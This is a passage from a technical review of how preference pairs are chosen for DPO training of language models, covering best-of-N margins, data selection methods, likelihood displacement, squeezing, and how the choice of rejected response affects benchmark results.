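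The differences in the table, which the paper calls margins, grow roughly in proportion to N. At N = 16 they would be almost four times as large. Wide margins make learning easier because a reward model can misjudge two responses by a lot and still rank them correctly.

The drawback concerns connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons determine the comparisons that matter at test time. Connectivity is the lowest ratio, over any two reward functions, of their mean squared disagreement about the training pairs to their mean squared disagreement about the test pairs. If it is near zero, two reward models can agree on the training data and still rank the test responses differently.

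With N = 2, any two candidates can end up in a pair. As N grows, the chosen response is almost always one of the very best. In the idealized best-vs-random case, the top response is then paired with every other response, and two middling responses are almost never paired with each other. In the idealized best-vs-worst case, only the comparison between the very best and very worst remains. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identified margin and connectivity as the factors that govern learning efficiency for preference data in general, but left open how to increase either in practice. With best-of-N data, developers can choose N, but raising it increases margin and reduces connectivity.

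Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N if labels are scarce, so that the model learns as much as possible from each pair. If labels are plentiful and generation is the bottleneck, they recommend a small N and more pairs. The first recommendation depends on what counts as a label. Finding the best of N in a knockout tournament takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons, or 15 for 16 candidates. The paper gives the number of comparisons as log₂N, which is actually the number of rounds. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many at a glance, as they might with images.

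The predicted trade-off appeared on synthetic data. Large N did better when there were few pairs, but N = 2 caught up at about 8,000 pairs and beat N = 8 by up to ten points at 131,072. For a more realistic test, the researchers generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and labelled them with a strong reward model. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, although the larger set required generating only half as many responses (16,384 against 32,768). Small N never overtook large N in this test. Best-vs-worst pairs beat best-vs-random pairs only when there were few of them, and with more data the two performed about the same.

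In these experiments, Pukdee and colleagues trained only reward models, each a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. DPO changes a model much more, and they leave the effect on trained policies open. Xiao and colleagues found that, for policies, pairing the best response with the worst gives worse results as the number of samples grows.

If the UltraFeedback result did carry over to DPO, Deng and colleagues' timings suggest that the choice of N would make little difference to the total time. With two epochs of training, the N = 16 data would take about 1.4 hours in all and the N = 2 data about 1.8 hours. With one epoch, N = 2 would be slightly faster, at 1.2 hours compared with 1.3.

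Developers can also change which candidates they generate. In the formulas, the margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates that score between them. Having many mediocre candidates therefore helps a reward model learn to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones. In a test on safety data with 512 pairs and N = 4, adding low-scoring candidates raised accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones lowered it substantially.

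### Training on a selected fraction of the pairs

If many pairs teach little, developers could find them first and train on the rest. Three methods do this, using very different criteria for which pairs to keep.

Deng and colleagues keep about 10% of the pairs. For each pair, they compute a score gap from an 8B reward model and an implicit margin from a 3B model that they first train with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They turn each measure into a probability that the label is right and combine the two as p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]. Two values of 0.9 give 0.99, but 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.5, so a pair needs support from both measures.

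Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, keep the easiest half of the pairs, those with the lowest average loss. They split the data in two, train a model with DPO on each half and measure each pair's loss under the model that was not trained on it. They average the losses over three random splits. The DPO loss falls as the implicit margin rises, so low-loss pairs are broadly those with large implicit margins.

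Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, the opposite end of the same scale. They justify this by the gradient weight, which, among pairs with a positive margin, is highest when the margin is near zero.

All three report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows. The random subsets are the same size as the selected ones.

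| Method | Model | Training data | All pairs | Random subset | Selected pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 28.6 | 22.7 | 30.0 |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | The model's own responses | 32.3 | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | Mistral 7B SFT | UltraFeedback | 15.1 | not reported | 27.1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 18.2 | not reported | 24.9 |
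| Qi and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Qi and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 18.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |

The random subsets show that the amount of redundant data varied by dataset. On best-vs-worst pairs of the model's own responses, a random tenth scored less than a point below the full set, which had about 54,000 more pairs. On Skywork, another public preference dataset, a random tenth did better than the full set. But on the ready-made UltraFeedback pairs, a random tenth left Llama 3 8B Instruct at about 23%, where it had started, so the extra pairs were useful there.

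Gao and colleagues report the largest gains, but they took their plain DPO results from another paper, so differences in tuning may account for part of the gains. They argue that the pairs they drop are too difficult for the model rather than mislabelled, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not help. But reversing them would not help if half were mislabelled either, since half would still be wrong afterwards. Better evidence is that the ideal share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B model.

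It is harder to explain how keeping the pairs with the smallest margins could work. Qi and colleagues rank margins by their signed value, so the bottom tenth can include pairs where the selecting model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. When Deng and colleagues trained on the 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins, the win rate was 37%, against 83% for random pairs. The two teams used different models for selection and training, and nobody has compared the two rules directly.

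The gradient argument also has a gap, because the weight depends on the margin under the current policy, while Qi and colleagues measure the margin with a different, already trained model. Their gains over a random tenth of the data are about 1 to 1.5 points on all four datasets they tried, which is modest given the extra work.

The reported time does include most of that work. On Skywork, computing the margins, selecting the pairs and training on them took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on all the pairs. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training took only about 13 of those 83 minutes, and a random tenth of the pairs would have needed only those 13. The 83 minutes leave out the time taken to train the ready-made model that supplied the margins.

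Gao and colleagues' method takes far more compute. It trains six models on half the data each, which amounts to three full passes, and the final run adds half a pass, so the method needs about 3.5 times the training of one ordinary run. The reported gains don't account for this extra training, although a developer could spread the compute used for the ranking over many runs by reusing it. A ranking from 3B models, which takes less compute to produce, also helped a 7B model, but somewhat less.

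Deng and colleagues also applied the method to DPO in rounds, keeping 5,000 of the 20,000 new pairs each time. After three rounds, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.5%, against 44.5% with all the pairs. Training on a quarter of the pairs saves less than three quarters of the time, because the candidate responses for all 20,000 pairs still have to be generated. By their timings, each round would take about 4.2 hours instead of 6.4, not counting selection, which they didn't time.

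Selecting pairs during training can take much more compute than it saves. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with a method that picks the prompts on which the policy is least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. A judge then labels each pair, which gets a low weight in training if the judge agrees with the policy's ranking and a high weight if it disagrees. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with this method and 9 seconds with random pairs. Yet random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of task, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge.

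The selection method did help in one unstable setting. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with two of the weaker judges, training on random pairs lowered its general benchmark scores by about 10 to 12 points on average, with huge variation between runs. Training on selected pairs left the scores almost unchanged.

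## When does a rejected response push the model the wrong way?

Some pairs harm the model rather than just wasting compute. The DPO loss depends only on the implicit margin, so training can lower the loss in unintended ways, such as by making the chosen response less probable. With β = 0.1, raising the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lowering the rejected one's by 10 gives a margin of 2. Lowering the chosen response's by 5 and the rejected one's by 25 gives the same margin, but the chosen response becomes about 150 times less probable, and the probability it lost goes to responses outside the pair.

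### The chosen response can lose probability too

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

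In a toy model, DPO training can shift probability to an answer that means the opposite of the preferred one. Suppose a policy answers a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and its hidden state is a single number s, which starts at 0. Each word has a fixed coefficient (2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never"), and the model adds s times this coefficient to the word's logit, the raw score behind its probability. Training the policy to prefer "No" to "Never" moves s in the direction of the difference between their coefficients, −2 − (−3) = 1, so s rises. The higher s adds to the logit of "Yes" and subtracts from the logits of "No" and "Never".

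| s | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 7% | 29% | 0.668 |
| 1 | 22% | 2% | 76% | 0.644 |

"No" and "Never" both point towards disagreement, but "Never" points further. Moving away from "Never" and towards "No" is therefore a move towards "Yes".

The same reasoning applies to real models, which have vectors with thousands of dimensions in place of these numbers. For one prompt with one-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that the push on the chosen token is more negative the more its vector aligns with the rejected token's vector. Tokens that align with the difference between the two vectors gain the most. The toy model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it keeps the words' coefficients fixed, and training them as well pushes the chosen word up. If training changes only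 the token vectors and leaves the hidden state fixed, the chosen token never loses probability.

The researchers then tested three real models on statements that the model had to accept or reject in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. For each pair of tokens, they did a separate DPO run on each of ten random prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest drop in the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
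| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | none |

These are the largest drops between any two training steps, so they make the effect look more lasting than it was. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average by step 5. By step 25 it was no longer among the three biggest gainers in any run, and most of the probability had moved to a lowercase "no" with a space in front. Among models that skipped the initial fine-tuning, only Gemma showed a noticeable rise in the probability of an opposite answer.

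For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter. Let S⁺ be the sum of the policy's hidden states over the chosen response and S⁻ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, as

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − ‖S⁺‖².

The score is high when the policy represents the two responses in similar ways, and computing it takes one forward pass over the data. To test the score, the paper ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by it, took groups of 512 at five points in the ranking and trained on each group separately. Training raised the probability of the chosen responses in low-scoring groups, but the higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen responses lost.

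The length of the rejected responses may explain some of this success. In these models, the hidden states of any two responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response raises the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses.

DPO can make the chosen response more likely, as it did in Razin and colleagues' low-scoring groups. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports a competing account, in which DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, log(π/π₀) equals minus the KL divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, so it is never positive. Chosen responses must therefore lose probability on average if they are typical of what the reference model writes, as they roughly are after SFT on those same responses. But selected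 responses need not be typical, so the argument doesn't show that the loss is inevitable.

Training can push the model the wrong way even when the chosen response becomes more probable. In an experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it, as intended, but another non-preferred response also gained probability because it was already probable after SFT. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the chosen one, but hardly affected unrelated ones.

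### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result comes from safety training. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of them for training. For each prompt, Gemma 2B IT or Llama 3 8B Instruct generated two responses. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the preferred one.

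Both models already refused most of these prompts, so in more than 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell similarly on the test prompts. The training's only goal was refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

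The remedy was to train on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. This was fewer than 20 pairs, but it raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but keeping more made the rate fall again. The low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so for this task, a developer who already has a judge could find most of them from the judge's labels, without computing hidden states.

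The experiment used a small dataset and the highest stable learning rate, so it shows what can happen more than what usually happens. Razin and colleagues don't claim that displacement is always harmful, and they note that DPO has improved many models. They also don't establish whether filtering by CHES score helps with general instruction following. The filter discards 85% to 95% of the data, which matters much more when training for a broad range of skills than for a single behaviour.

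Displacement could also do harm in math. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers found DPO to hurt math and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one. Its method, ComPO, handles pairs with small margins separately.

### Holding up the chosen response in the loss

Developers can also keep the data and change the loss. The simplest change adds a supervised term for the chosen response:

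L = L(DPO) − α log π(y⁺|x).

The push on the chosen response's log-probability then has strength β·σ(−m) + α. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.1 and α = 1 as common settings. With these, the strength at the first step is 0.05 + 1, so the α term is 20 times as strong as DPO's own push on that response. This ratio grows as the policy learns the pair. In the paper's plots of the loss for a simple case with one pair, values of α up to 0.1 left the original problem in place, 1 fixed it, and 10 drew the policy far from the reference model.

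In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the fall in refusals but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The best weight for the term, α, was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma, so developers probably have to tune it for each model.

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. It subtracts λ · max(0, −h(y⁺)) from the margin, where h is the implicit reward. In the earlier case, the chosen response's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected response's by 25. With λ = 5, the penalty is 2.5, so the margin drops from 2 to −0.5 and the loss is high again. But the policy can restore the margin to 2 by lowering the rejected response's log-probability by another 25, without raising the chosen one. Cho and colleagues make the more general criticism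 that the penalty doesn't stop the rejected response from dominating the loss.

Their own method, Bounded DPO, limits how much the policy can gain by lowering the rejected response. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability of that response with a mixture,

λ · π(y⁻|x) + (1 − λ) · π₀(y⁻|x).

With λ = 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so making the rejected response less likely can add at most β · log 2 to the margin. The rest must come from the chosen response. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability. The proof doesn't cover the case where many pairs share the same parameters. Cho and colleagues also report better results than with the other losses.

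*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the distance measure that ties the policy to the reference model. All these methods add settings to tune or depart from the original DPO objective, and none of them removes mislabeled pairs from the data.

### Rejecting what the policy would hardly ever write

A different failure occurs when the rejected response is already very improbable. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call it the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. If a training step of size η lowers the log-probability of token y, the logits change as follows:

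- for y itself, z rises by η(p − 1), which is a fall;
- for every other token, z rises by ηp, where p is that token's current probability.

Tokens that are already likely get the largest boost. Suppose a model is completing "The sky was" with one of four words, and we take a step of size 1 to reject either the least likely word or the most likely one.

| Next word | Before | After rejecting "green" | After rejecting "blue" |
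| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| blue | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| grey | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| clear | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| green | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Rejecting "green" lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but lowers the combined probability of "grey" and "clear" by nearly ten. All of the lost probability goes to "blue". When "blue" is rejected instead, the probability it loses is spread over the alternatives.

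This calculation leaves out the push on the chosen response. Where the two responses first differ, they still share the same context, so the squeezing terms from the two pushes cancel. After that their contexts differ, and the terms no longer cancel completely. Ren and Sutherland left the full interaction to future work. In their experiments, they trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dialogues or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked responses that were not in the training data, including paraphrases, answers to other questions and scrambled text.

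During DPO, the log-probabilities of all these responses fell. To find out where the probability had gone, the researchers took the policy's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The policy was concentrating much more probability on tokens that were already likely, which could explain why some models start repeating phrases after long DPO runs. The effect was stronger after a longer SFT stage, which makes the initial distribution more peaked.

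To fix this, they run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are less improbable. Two judges compared the resulting models with models given the usual SFT.

| DPO epochs | Win rate, ChatGPT as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT takes compute, and the models start out slightly worse because it has just trained them to imitate bad answers. After two epochs, about the length of most DPO runs, the gain is large according to one judge and negligible according to the other.

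Sampling the rejected responses from the policy itself also reduces squeezing, because sampled responses tend to be likely under the policy. Responses from a much smaller model carry a greater risk of squeezing, although the Olmo 3 developers used them with good results. But on-policy sampling doesn't prevent displacement. In the refusal experiment, the refusal rate fell sharply even though the policy had generated every response.

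*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as one phenomenon. It traces the problem to updates along directions in which the loss curves sharply, and counters it with an optimization method that avoids those directions. Squeezing and displacement overlap, since the chosen response can lose probability in both, but they lead to different advice on choosing rejected responses. Razin and colleagues' results favour rejected responses that are clearly different from the chosen one, whereas Ren and Sutherland's favour ones the policy might plausibly write. A harmful answer sampled from the policy satisfies both conditions.

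*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an "easy negative". The DPO weight shrinks for such pairs, but often too little to suppress the push on the rejected response. The paper attributes squeezing to this unregulated push rather than to preference training itself.

However, simply weakening the push could make the model generalize less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of the chosen and rejected responses at different points in DPO training. Early on, learning from the rejected responses opposes the overall direction of training. Later, it helps shape the model's behaviour on data unlike the training set, which may be one reason DPO generalizes better than SFT.

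### Near-copies of the chosen response

*Smaug* linked the loss of probability to pairs with a low edit distance, where only a few changes turn one response into the other. The shared opening of such a pair cancels out of the gradient, but the shared text after the first difference does not. Suppose two responses differ in one word, and the policy gives the next shared token a probability of 0.9 after the right word and 0.6 after the wrong one. The push on a token's own logit is proportional to one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the token up by 0.1 in the chosen response and down by 0.4 in the rejected one. Because the contexts are nearly identical, each push largely carries over to the other context. The net push is about −0.3, so a perfectly good token loses probability in both responses.

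Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, tested an extreme case. They used Nectar, a dataset of prompts with seven ranked responses each, and took the top-ranked response as the chosen one. They then randomly switched two tokens in a copy of that response and added this noisy copy to the candidates for rejection. The models started from Llama 3.1 8B after SFT. The figures are win rates in percent, and those for tests with the noisy copy include standard deviations over three runs.

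| How the rejected response was picked | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 without noisy copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the noisy copy | 1.08 ± 0.6 | 3.17 ± 0.9 | not applicable |
| At random | 23.62 ± 2.81 | 50.51 ± 5.59 | 33.74 |
| MC-PO | 28.98 ± 1.34 | 58.09 ± 2.63 | 35.84 |

Always rejecting the copy ruined the model. The model learned from these pairs only that two tokens were out of place, and nothing about good and bad answers. Training on them also made much of the chosen text less likely. A random draw would pick the copy about one time in six if all five other candidates stayed in the pool, and rejecting it that often was enough to lower the score by ten points.

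Chen and colleagues' own method, MC-PO, is more likely to pick candidates with a high implicit reward. They describe it as robust to this noise, but it also lost seven points. One reason could be that all implicit rewards are zero at the first step, so the method starts by picking candidates at random.

Edit distance is a poor warning sign on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues also sorted UltraFeedback pairs into groups by edit distance, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all the groups, including those with similar wording. Different models wrote the responses in that dataset, so it probably contains few near-copies. A filter that removed every pair with similar wording would also discard useful minimal pairs, such as those in *HII-DPO*.

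### Good answers marked as bad

A false negative pushes the policy away from a good answer. False negatives become more common as the policy improves if a method always rejects the policy's own response in favour of a trusted answer.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, address this without a reward model or judge. Their method, Self-Contrast, works as follows:

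1. Fine-tune the model on the target answers.
2. Sample 32 responses to each prompt.
3. Use a separate embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to measure how similar each response is to the target.
4. Drop the most similar responses, and draw the rejected ones from those that remain.

The filter kept only the least similar 25% for general chat data and the least similar 75% for HH. SPIN rejects a random response from the same model, so comparing against it shows how much the filter adds. Both methods here use one rejected response per prompt, while standard DPO uses the dataset's labelled pairs.

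| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat data | MT-Bench, Nectar data | Win rate on HH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
| Standard DPO | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |

The filter improved on SPIN by about 0.2 points on MT-Bench and nearly four percentage points on HH. The gains are modest but appear on all three datasets. Fewer false negatives may not be the only reason. Dropping responses that resemble the target also removes pairs whose two responses are similar, and Razin and colleagues' work suggests this would reduce displacement.

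As Liu and colleagues filtered more strictly, keeping as little as the least similar sixteenth of responses, a reward model more often scored the rejected response below the target, but the trained model eventually got worse. The least similar responses are often off-topic or so obviously bad that the model learns little from them. The method also needs a target answer for every prompt and 32 samples to get one rejected response, although the leftover samples can supply more.

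Similarity to the target is also an unreliable measure of quality. In math, a solution with one wrong number closely resembles the target, so the filter would probably drop it even though it is wrong. A correct solution that uses another method may look different enough to stay in the pool and be used as a rejected response. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Self-Contrast with one rejected response lowered the score from 38.7 to 37.3 after training on UltraChat but raised it from 41.2 to 47.5 after training on Nectar.

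### Learning the wrong difference

A model can learn the wrong thing from a correctly labeled pair. If chosen responses are usually longer, use more headings or come from a different model, the policy can widen the margin by learning that difference. An error in reasoning may appear in a single pair and affect a few tokens, but a difference in style can recur in every pair and affect almost every token, so its effects add up. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, training on pairs with three section headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one produced a model that wrote 81 headings.

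Such a cue can also weaken training on what developers want to teach. Suppose training on style makes each token in a 500-token chosen response 2% more probable and leaves the rejected response's probability unchanged. The chosen response's log-probability rises by about 10. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 1 and the pair's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27, even if the policy has learned nothing about which answer is correct.

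Some evidence suggests that models are sensitive to who wrote a text. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models on one type of response and measured the effect on others. Training on one text written by ChatGPT raised the probability of other ChatGPT texts, regardless of their meaning. They suspect that each model has characteristic phrases that identify its writing. If a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak one writes every rejected response, the policy may learn the differences in phrasing along with, or instead of, the differences in quality.

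Training can also stall when responses come from an unfamiliar source. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) considers chosen responses that the reference model would almost never write, such as descriptions corrected by an expert. If the log-probability of one such response rises from −500 to −450, its implicit reward with β = 0.1 is 5. If the rejected response's log-probability hasn't changed, the pair's weight has fallen to 0.007. The policy then learns almost nothing more from the pair, even though the chosen response is still far too improbable to appear. The paper proposes fine-tuning on the corrected responses first and starting DPO from the resulting model, which adds a training stage.

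Length is the most familiar of these shortcuts. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists "length explosion" among DPO's known problems. The Olmo 3 developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in some of their data, which removes the most obvious cue but also discards pairs in which the better answer needed to be longer. In the blog post *Fixing DPO but I have a dinner reservation …*, Kyunghyun Cho relays reports from students that DPO can favour long responses even when the chosen and rejected ones do not differ in length. These reports are anecdotal, but if they hold up, balancing the pairs won't remove the whole bias.

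If the same model writes both responses, they won't differ in ways that reveal which model wrote each one, but they are more likely to be too similar. Training on pairs of refusals from one model, which shared a style, made Llama stop refusing.

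## Should the rejected response be random, the worst, or in between?

Once a reward model has scored every candidate, developers must decide how far down the ranking to go for the rejected response. The clearest finding is that a response that scores almost as well as the chosen one makes a poor rejected response. Some experiments also suggest avoiding the lowest-scoring response in a large sample. In the wide range between these extremes, differences in results are mostly small and often within the noise.

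### An early comparison on Llama 2

Khaki and colleagues compared the rules directly in 2024, using their 16 responses per prompt from Llama 2 7B. They took 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 12,193 from WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. The AlpacaEval figures are percentage win rates on 300 questions from the benchmark's original version.

| Training | MT-Bench, Anthropic prompts | AlpacaEval, Anthropic prompts | MT-Bench, WebGPT prompts | AlpacaEval, WebGPT prompts |
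| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 5.12 | 60.2 | 5.12 | 60.2 |
| Best-vs-worst | 5.34 | 72.5 | 5.24 | 69.2 |
| Best-vs-random | 5.07 | 70.0 | 5.04 | 69.9 |
| The dataset's own pairs | 5.26 | 65.3 | 5.14 | 65.6 |

Each AlpacaEval figure has a standard error of about 2.6 to 2.8 points, which is too large to show whether best-vs-worst or best-vs-random is better, and which one scores higher depends on the set of prompts. On MT-Bench, best-vs-worst scores higher for both sets, in both the first and second turns of the conversations, but the differences are small and reported without error bars. Best-vs-random left the model slightly below its starting point on MT-Bench but about ten points above it on AlpacaEval.

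The paper's own method keeps every pair whose score gap exceeds a minimum. Khaki and colleagues varied the threshold η and the scale τ separately, but these affect the data only by setting that minimum, which equals τ · log[η/(1 − η)]. Their runs on the Anthropic prompts are easier to compare when sorted by minimum gap.

| Minimum score gap | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
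| 1.39 (η = 0.80, τ = 1) | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7 |
| 1.39 (η = 0.85, τ = 0.8) | 63,796 | 5.31 | 77.3 |
| 1.56 | 45,668 | 5.51 | 76.9 |
| 1.73 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2 |
| 1.91 | 22,951 | 5.40 | 71.0 |
| 2.08 | 16,160 | 5.43 | 71.3 |
| 2.20 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8 |

The first two runs have almost the same minimum gap and number of pairs, so they unintentionally come close to repeating the same experiment. Their AlpacaEval scores differ by 2.3 points, nearly as much as the difference between best-vs-worst and best-vs-random.

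AlpacaEval results mostly improve as the minimum gap falls, but this doesn't show that smaller gaps are better. The lowest minimum gives five times as many pairs as the highest and, because every run lasted four epochs, about five times as many training steps. It also keeps all the pairs with large gaps. On the WebGPT prompts, with the same reward model, lowering the minimum from 1.73 to 1.39 doubled the number of pairs but cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

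Khaki and colleagues also tested their method with only as many pairs as prompts. On the Anthropic prompts it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, against 5.34 for best-vs-worst, so most of its advantage there seems to come from having more pairs. On WebGPT the scores were 5.35 and 5.24, but the two runs used different reward models.

### More samples, but no better results

With 16 samples, the lowest-scored response is usually bad but not extremely so. Xiao and colleagues studied what happens with many more samples. For both Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they used a base model that they fine-tuned on UltraChat dialogues and the developer's own instruction-tuned model. Each model answered the UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored the responses.

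They first applied best-vs-worst to samples of 5 to 200 responses. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected lowest score falls further below the mean as the sample grows, but each additional response lowers it by less. The table shows the expected position of the lowest score next to the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2. The highest score is expected to be equally far above the mean, so the expected gap between the two is twice the figure in the second column.

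| Responses per prompt | Lowest score, in standard deviations below the mean | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 31.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 45.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.9 |
| 60 | 2.32 | 43.0 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 43.1 |
| 400 | 2.97 | 42.0 |

The paper describes this as a decline with sample size, which is right for this model beyond 20 responses. The trend is less clear for the other three models. Between 5 and 200 responses, the fine-tuned Llama went from 16.6% to 16.8%, the fine-tuned Mistral from 16.0% to 15.9%, and Mistral Instruct from 31.0% to 33.5%. The average over all four models barely changed (27.2% against 27.3%). A safer conclusion is that sampling 40 times as many responses brought no benefit.

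That is still a bad result for the rule, because sampling takes a lot of compute. At the rates Deng and colleagues measured, generating and scoring 200 responses per prompt for 20,000 prompts would take about 140 hours on four A100 GPUs, compared with 3.5 hours for five per prompt.

### Seven positions on the score scale

To find out which part of the scale caused the problem, Xiao and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of the 200 scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the highest-scored, the lowest-scored, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. For each of the four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 policies in all.

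The table shows the length-controlled win rates with the highest-scored response as the chosen one. The last two rows are for comparison.

| Rejected response | Llama 3 8B SFT | Mistral 7B SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8 | 15.9 | 43.1 | 33.5 |
| 2 standard deviations below the mean | 19.1 | 19.6 | 48.1 | 34.2 |
| 1 below | 18.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
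| At the mean | 17.8 | 17.3 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| 1 above | 17.6 | 16.1 | 38.1 | 23.3 |
| 2 above | 10.6 | 8.0 | 25.9 | 19.8 |
| Best-vs-worst of five | 16.6 | 16.0 | 45.2 | 31.0 |
| No preference training | 7.5 | 6.9 | 23.8 | 17.6 |

Rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean works best for all four models, but the position matters more for some models than others. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate stays within half a point of its best at every position from there up to the mean. For Mistral Instruct, it falls by more than five points over the same range, while rejecting the lowest response reduces it by less than a point. Mistral Instruct was the only model trained with β = 0.1 rather than 0.01, so this difference may come from that setting rather than the model.

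Pairs that are close in score do much more damage. When the rejected response was two standard deviations above the mean, training added only one to three points to the starting model's win rate. Llama 3 8B Instruct also had a poor win rate, 34.63%, when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one was one above. The training loss may help explain why, since it barely fell when the highest-scoring response was paired with a rejected response two standard deviations above the mean. Deng and colleagues saw the same in their near-ties.

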